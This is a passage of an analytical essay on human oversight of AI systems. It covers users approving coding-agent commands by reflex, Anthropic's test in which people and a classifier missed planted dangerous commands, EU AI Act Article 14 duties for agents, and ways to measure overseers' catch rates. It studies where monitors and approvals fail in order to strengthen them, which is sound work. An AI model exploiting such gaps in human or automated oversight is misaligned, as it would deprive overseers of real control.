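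Users may now be approving commands by reflex. As with the low override rate in Poland, the 97% approval rate alone does not prove this, because most of the commands were probably safe. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites an earlier figure of 93%. The increase could reflect better commands as easily as lazier users.

The experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers knew which command was dangerous, but it has limits. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and programmers might be more careful with a real project, or less careful near a deadline. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic's article does not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the same test, so the comparison covers only the catch rate, not the false override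 rate. But even if programmers on real projects caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss more than half.

The more favourable interpretation is that experienced users have sensibly moved from approving to monitoring. Anthropic takes this view, arguing that they interrupt more often because they have developed better instincts about when to step in. Use by its own staff fits this argument, since the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In the August data, users rejected only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they evidently read some of what they approve.

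The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical about the same study and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". An increase from 5% to 9% is large in relative terms but still leaves about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Some of the added interruptions may replace rejections, because a user who approves everything automatically can stop a bad command only by interrupting the agent. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

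Users interrupt agents for various reasons. In about a third of cases, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, which would include catching some mistakes. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Sometimes users had enough help to continue alone. An interruption is therefore a sign that somebody was present, but not necessarily that they caught an error.

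The reflex interpretation is better supported for approvals of single actions. The data shows that people monitor their agents to some extent, but it doesn't measure how well. To measure that, researchers would have to insert a dangerous action into a session with automatic approval and see whether the user interrupted in time. Until someone runs this test, the 13.6% figure is a good reason to distrust frequent approval prompts, but not evidence that monitoring works better.

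Anthropic argues for fewer prompts on safety grounds, but it also has a commercial interest in them, because customers get more done when the agent does not have to wait. The company reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. That interest is a reason for an independent team to repeat the experiment, although the result agrees with what the EDPS and others have found about automation bias.

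Banks should also be careful about copying programmers' habits. A programmer can run the new code, see whether it works and restore the old version if it doesn't. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. A bank could adopt plan approvals, which users seem to take seriously, without letting an agent send large transfers on its own.

### What Article 14 would require of an agent

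The AI Act does not mention agents, but its definition of an AI system covers them because it includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs influence their surroundings. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on what it does, in which field, and whose rights it affects. The best data on approvals comes from coding agents, but under this classification they would normally face only the Act's transparency rules, so Article 14 would not require human oversight of them.

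An agent that screens job applicants, by contrast, is high-risk, so Article 14 will apply to it once the postponed duties begin. A customer service agent can also become high-risk if a company connects it to decisions about credit. A company could make that connection in an afternoon, which is why Nannini and colleagues say that a provider's basic task is to list every external action the agent can take, the systems and data it uses, and the people it affects.

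Suppose an employer's recruitment agent reads CVs, ranks the candidates, invites some of them to interviews and sends rejections to the rest. Article 14 would not require a recruiter to approve each step. But several of the abilities it lists for overseers become harder to provide than for software that only proposes a ranking:

- To understand and monitor the agent, the recruiter needs a readable record of its steps. The final list would not show that the agent had failed to open 30 of the CVs.
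- To reverse an output, the recruiter has to act before it takes effect. Nobody can recall a rejection email that a candidate has read, so the agent should hold rejections until the recruiter has had time to check them.
- To stop the agent in a safe state, the provider has to decide what happens to unfinished work. If the agent stops after inviting half of the shortlist, the recruiter must be able to see who is still waiting.

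Article 14 ties oversight to a system's autonomy, so a more autonomous agent should have stronger oversight measures. In practice, the opposite seems to happen. On Anthropic's service for software developers, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Anthropic offers the reasonable explanation that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A provider could still comply with other measures, such as holding periods and limits on what the agent may do, but it could not use the agent's autonomy as an excuse for weak oversight.

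Another problem is that an agent may adapt as it works, by storing information from earlier tasks or trying a new approach after a failure. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This conclusion is strict but sound for oversight, because a recruiter who learned the agent's weaknesses in January may be watching for the wrong mistakes by June.

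When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and the Act's official help desk described its thinking on them as "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues expect the harmonised standard for Article 14 to deal with agents, since a standard that ignored systems with many autonomous steps would not serve its purpose. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicted that the planned standards would probably not fully address the risks. Until the standard is finished, each provider has to decide for itself how often a person should be able to step in.

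### Can more testing make up for fewer approvals?

The expert group's rule that weaker oversight requires more testing and stricter governance seems well suited to AI agents. But nobody could tell how much extra testing would make up for a given loss of oversight.

Anthropic's experiment partly fills this gap. It tested manual approval and the classifier that replaced it on the same dangerous commands, so the two can be compared directly. People who approved each action by hand missed 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, which shows how far formal oversight can mislead anyone applying the rule. An organisation that applies the rule should therefore start from the share of errors its overseers catch, not the number of approvals it asks them for.

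However, testers can try only a tiny sample of what an agent might do. If an agent chooses among ten tools at each step, there are ten billion possible sequences of ten steps, before counting the different files, customers and amounts involved. Even in Anthropic's test, the classifier let through 116 commands that its developers knew to be dangerous.

The rule's other half, stricter governance, is therefore more important for agents than for software that makes recommendations. If the bank limits its disputes agent to 200 refunds a day of at most $100 each, the agent cannot pay out more than $20,000 a day, whatever steps it takes. The limit works even if nobody predicted the mistake, provided the bank enforces it outside the agent. It would not prevent other harm, such as blocking the wrong customer's card, so the bank would need a separate limit for each kind of action.

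The OCC's principle also usefully corrects the EU rule. The OCC suggests that uses with serious consequences may need closer oversight, independent validation and tighter limits together, rather than one in place of another. This suits the agent that sends large transfers, where a single missed error could cost more than a year of approvals. For the disputes agent, the EU rule is probably enough, and the bank could reasonably replace most approvals with tests, limits and a person who can pause the agent.

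The testing also has to match the setting in which the agent is used. In late October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but the figures in its article apply only to Claude Code. A classifier that recognises a command to delete a database may be worse at recognising an email that should not go to a customer. A bank that wanted to use it to check emails would need test results from its own emails.

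## Testing whether oversight works

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) objects that governments rely on people to check algorithms without first testing whether those people can do it.

### The case against human oversight policies

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven, including the EU guidelines of 2019, call for "meaningful" human involvement. All 41 assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green concludes that most of the research suggests they can't.

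Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green thinks training and better screens would help only partly. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder for them than making the prediction.

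Green also argues that promising human oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's doubts about its accuracy. If an agency expects its staff to override an algorithm often, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

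The claim that people cannot do the job is too sweeping. Allegheny's staff noticed many scores that were too low, and in the meta-analysis people who were better than the AI at a task improved on its results. Green mentions the Allegheny finding but gives more weight to studies with the opposite result. The policy argument still holds, because results vary so much that an agency cannot assume its own staff will succeed.

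Green would replace these policies with "institutional oversight", which puts the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in writing why its use is acceptable at all, how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that task. If the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

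These experiments would start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then move to the kind of staff the agency employs. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring its overseers after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

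This proposal is demanding. Councillors may be poor judges of an experiment, and a long approval process could delay a tool that would have corrected many human mistakes. But it directly addresses the weakness that ALTAI and the AI RMF share, because an agency would need evidence before describing its reviewers as a safeguard. Green also sets a limit on what such evidence can prove, since catching every error in a surveillance system does not answer objections to the surveillance itself.

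### Who takes the blame

Untested oversight can also harm the overseer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another, misleading reading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage led to the accident.

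Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had earlier admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The operators and detectives in these cases did make mistakes, and neither Elish nor Green denies it. They object that the inquiry tends to stop with the person closest to the failure. Test results would make it harder to stop there. If a hospital's own records showed that its nurses caught a third of the software's errors when they had forty seconds for each patient, the hospital could hardly blame the next missed error on one nurse's carelessness.

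Overseers may notice the mismatch themselves. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than participants with one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may differ from how responsible a court or an employer would consider them.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to describe language about human involvement that presents an AI system as favorably as possible without disclosing its drawbacks. They compare it to greenwashing and mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop".

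The phrase "in the loop" makes sense in control engineering. For example, a remote operator steers a robot, sensors report what the robot did, and the operator adjusts the next command. A loan officer who approves a recommendation, however, does not normally learn how the loan turned out. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A supplier can therefore use the phrase for anything from a person who controls every decision to one who receives a weekly email.

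Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person takes part in training the system or in its decisions, what effect they have on those decisions, and what evidence supports this. If the person has no evident effect, they consider the claim of human oversight likely to be humanwashing. That may be unfair to a small organisation that has honestly never measured the effect. Still, it would be hard to find better questions for a buyer to ask a supplier, and a supplier with nothing to hide should be able to answer them.

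### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the criticism seriously but warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what success would be. They treat risk reduction as its main purpose and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- **Causal power.** They can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
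- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** They can decide on an action and carry it out, which is difficult for somebody who is exhausted or whose job is so dull that their mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could have everything else on this list and use it to reject people of colour.

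On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. This helps explain what is wrong with a moral crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island were blamed even though they lacked important knowledge about the reactor, and so did not meet the conditions for full responsibility.

Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 of the AI Act covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control, though unsystematically, and contains little about intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions, but suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

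To see how an organisation could check the conditions, suppose a city's housing office uses software that recommends whether to approve each application for emergency rent support, and an officer reviews every recommendation. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

| Condition | A check the housing office could fail | Framework wording it would make concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An officer reverses 20 test recommendations without asking anyone. Do all 20 decision letters change? | EU guidelines, HITL: "capability for human intervention" |
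| Epistemic access | With only the information normally on screen, does each officer catch at least 40 of the 50 known errors in a set of old cases? | NIST, MAP 3.4: operators' proficiency |
| Self-control | Is the catch rate in the last hour of a shift within ten percentage points of the rate in the first hour? | AI Act, Article 14: "remain aware" of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | Do officers still correct as many errors when the office is behind on its targets? Do they wrongly override recommendations equally often for applicants of every nationality? | NIST, Appendix C: "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output" |

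The checks on intentions can detect only the traces that a conflict of interest or a prejudice would probably leave, not what an officer is thinking. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness, and who may neglect one duty for the other. They also suggest that having to file a report after each override may discourage overseers from overriding, which is consistent with the Polish record.

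Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because a factory robot and an admissions system require different amounts. They write that overseers have enough knowledge if it lets them achieve their objectives. This standard is reasonable, but to confirm that overseers meet it, an organisation has to find out whether they actually achieve their objectives, rather than look at a training record.

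### The Dagstuhl framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Its framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science.

They divide oversight into at least three layers. In the housing office, the officer who corrects individual recommendations provides real-time oversight. A team that studies several weeks of decisions and can have the software retrained provides systemic oversight. This team might notice that the software refuses too many people from one district. A compliance officer who enforces legal and contractual duties provides the third layer.

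The framework includes a template for documenting who watches what, how they decide and how they can intervene. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it revealed a problem that a checklist could easily have missed: two people were formally responsible for oversight, and each might leave the work to the other. The trials tested whether the template helped people think about oversight, but did not measure whether overseers caught more errors afterwards. Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight as an open problem.

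### A worked example

Suppose the housing office's software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The officers override 60 recommendations, and half of those overrides are mistakes.

| | Officer overrides | Officer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is wrong | 30 (error corrected) | 20 (error missed) | 50 |
| Recommendation is right | 30 (new error) | 920 (correct decision) | 950 |
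| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The override rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The catch rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the false override rate is 30 out of 950, or about 3.2%. The officers are clearly not approving everything automatically, but despite these respectable-looking figures, the office still makes 50 wrong decisions, made up of the 20 errors that officers missed and the 30 they introduced. It would have made the same number by following the software every time.

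At five minutes each, 1,000 reviews also take about 83 hours, or more than two weeks of one officer's time. The office may still consider this worthwhile if the 30 corrected errors were refusals that would have made people lose their homes and the 30 new ones were small overpayments. It would have to record the type of each error to know this.

The office could have learned almost nothing from the override rate alone. Sixty overrides could have left as few as 10 wrong decisions, if the officers had caught all 50 errors, or as many as 110, if they had caught none.

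More generally, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false override rate. The share of final decisions that are wrong is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Oversight reduces errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When 5% of recommendations are wrong, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate. The officers' ratio is exactly 19, so they break even.

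If the software improved so that only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and the officers' two rates stayed the same, the officers would correct six errors and introduce about 31. The office would make about 35 wrong decisions, compared with 10 without the officers. In practice the rates would probably change, but an office that kept its old procedure after the upgrade would not know in which direction.

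### Why a higher catch rate can be worse

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection problem, in which a person looks for evidence of an error and acts once there is enough of it. Officers told to override whenever they have doubts would be acting on weaker evidence, so they would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

The next table applies the simplest version of signal detection theory to the housing office. It assumes that only the officers' willingness to override changes, not their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

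| When officers override | Errors caught | Right recommendations overridden | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when fairly sure | 20 of 50 | 9 of 950 | 39 |
| As in the example | 30 of 50 | 30 of 950 | 50 |
| At the slightest doubt | 40 of 50 | 97 of 950 | 107 |

The most cautious officers catch the fewest errors, but their offices end up with the fewest wrong decisions. Rewarding staff only for a high catch rate could therefore make an organisation's decisions worse. To improve both rates at once, the organisation has to make errors easier to recognise by giving staff better information, more time or more practice.

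The framework's questions about monitoring and intervention can help the office choose among these. For each of the 20 missed errors, it could ask whether the relevant information was available, whether the officer noticed it, whether they interpreted it correctly, and whether they could act. If the proof of income was missing from the screen in 12 cases, more training would waste money. If officers instead saw the problem in 12 cases but did not override the system, the office should look at its targets and its managers.

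### How to estimate the rates

The office can read the override rate from its logs. To calculate the other two rates, it needs to know which recommendations were right, and it has three main ways to find out.

The office can plant test cases, mixing applications with known answers into the officers' normal work. This measures the catch rate directly, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 72%. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Officers may recognise the test cases, or become more alert if the test makes errors much more common than usual. The office must ensure that no planted decision affects a real applicant. In child protection, even a harmless fake report would take staff away from a real family.

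Planted cases are less suitable for measuring the false override rate because false overrides are rare. In a test with 50 correct recommendations, the officers in the example would wrongly override only one or two.

A blind second review works better for that. Another officer decides the same application without seeing the recommendation or the first officer's decision. The office could have all 60 overrides reviewed again in five hours. Finding missed errors takes longer, because they are scattered among 940 accepted recommendations. A random sample of 200 would take almost 17 hours to review and would contain about four missed errors.

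The second officer also makes mistakes. If they were wrong in 5% of cases, they would wrongly disagree with about ten of the correct decisions in that sample, more than twice the number of real errors. Someone else therefore has to settle the disagreements. If both officers learned the job from the same manual, they may also share a misunderstanding that a second review won't reveal.

The office can also wait for later outcomes, such as successful appeals. These come from real cases, but appeals can reveal only wrongful refusals, because nobody appeals against money they should not have received. The decision can also change the outcome. If a tenant receives support and keeps their home, the office cannot tell whether they would have lost it without that support.

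A sensible office would use planted cases to measure the catch rate, second reviews to check overrides, and appeals as a warning of errors that nobody thought to test for.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these methods become much weaker when experts disagree about what the right decision would have been. For example, if the rules grant rent support in cases of "exceptional hardship", two experienced officers may read the same file and reach different but defensible conclusions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* raises the same difficulty for fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once. An overseer who corrects an unfair pattern under one definition could create one under another.

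The office can still test parts of the work. Some errors are clear even when the right decision is not, for example if the software read a monthly income as a weekly one. The office can also give officers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or nationality. If an officer overrides one refusal and accepts the other, one of those decisions is wrong, even if the office can't tell which. Giving officers the same file again some months later would show whether they make the same decision.

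These tests measure consistency, and an officer can be consistently wrong. If a panel of experts could not say which recommendations were wrong, the office has little basis for claiming that its officers correct them. For these disputed judgments, the office should report how often reviewers agree, without calling the result a catch rate. It should also justify its decisions some other way, such as through clearer rules or a good appeals process.

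### How often to test, and at what cost

Testing 20 officers on 50 cases each takes about 83 hours, the same as the 1,000 reviews in the example, plus time to prepare the cases and analyse the results. *How to Test for Compliance* warns that such studies need people trained in psychology or user research, and that results may not apply in other settings. It also leaves open whether organisations should repeat the studies after every software update or change of staff.

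The paper's suggested compromise is to begin with a checklist and add an empirical test if the results are unclear. But a checklist can give clear results that are misleading, as it did for the triage hospital. It would be better to decide whether to test based on the stakes. A company that uses AI to sort its holiday photographs doesn't need to test its overseers. An office whose decisions can make people homeless should test them even if its paperwork is in order, and again whenever retraining may have changed the software's errors.

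An organisation should also decide in advance what counts as a pass. The paper points out that, without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, and an auditor who reviews one later may be told that it was the "best possible" option.

### Who uses such tests?

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has come closest to recommending planted cases. The *Human review* page of its audit toolkit lists, as an option to consider, "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information. The description is unclear, but the exercises seem intended to test whether reviewers will disagree with the AI when they should. The ICO also advises organisations to log human reviews, including overrides and the reasons for them, and to test the process on a sample of decisions.

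As early as 2019, the ICO said that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke with 30 employers about their use of automated recruitment tools, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most of them believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence often suggested otherwise. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those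 rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

This case also shows why an average catch rate can mislead. Suppose a recruitment tool makes 50 wrong recommendations, 30 among green candidates and 20 among red ones. A manager who catches every error among the greens and none among the reds has a catch rate of 60%, the same as the housing officers' rate, but the rate for good candidates wrongly marked red is zero. An employer should therefore calculate a separate rate for each kind of recommendation, and plant some of its test cases among the applications managers are least likely to read.

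The ICO tells employers to ensure meaningful human involvement in the decision about every candidate, or else to treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards. It did not report testing the managers with planted cases. Some companies have gone further. Anthropic planted a dangerous command among its testers' approval prompts and published how often they caught it. Microsoft's 2022 standard required its teams to evaluate overseers in realistic conditions, but the company has published no comparable figure.
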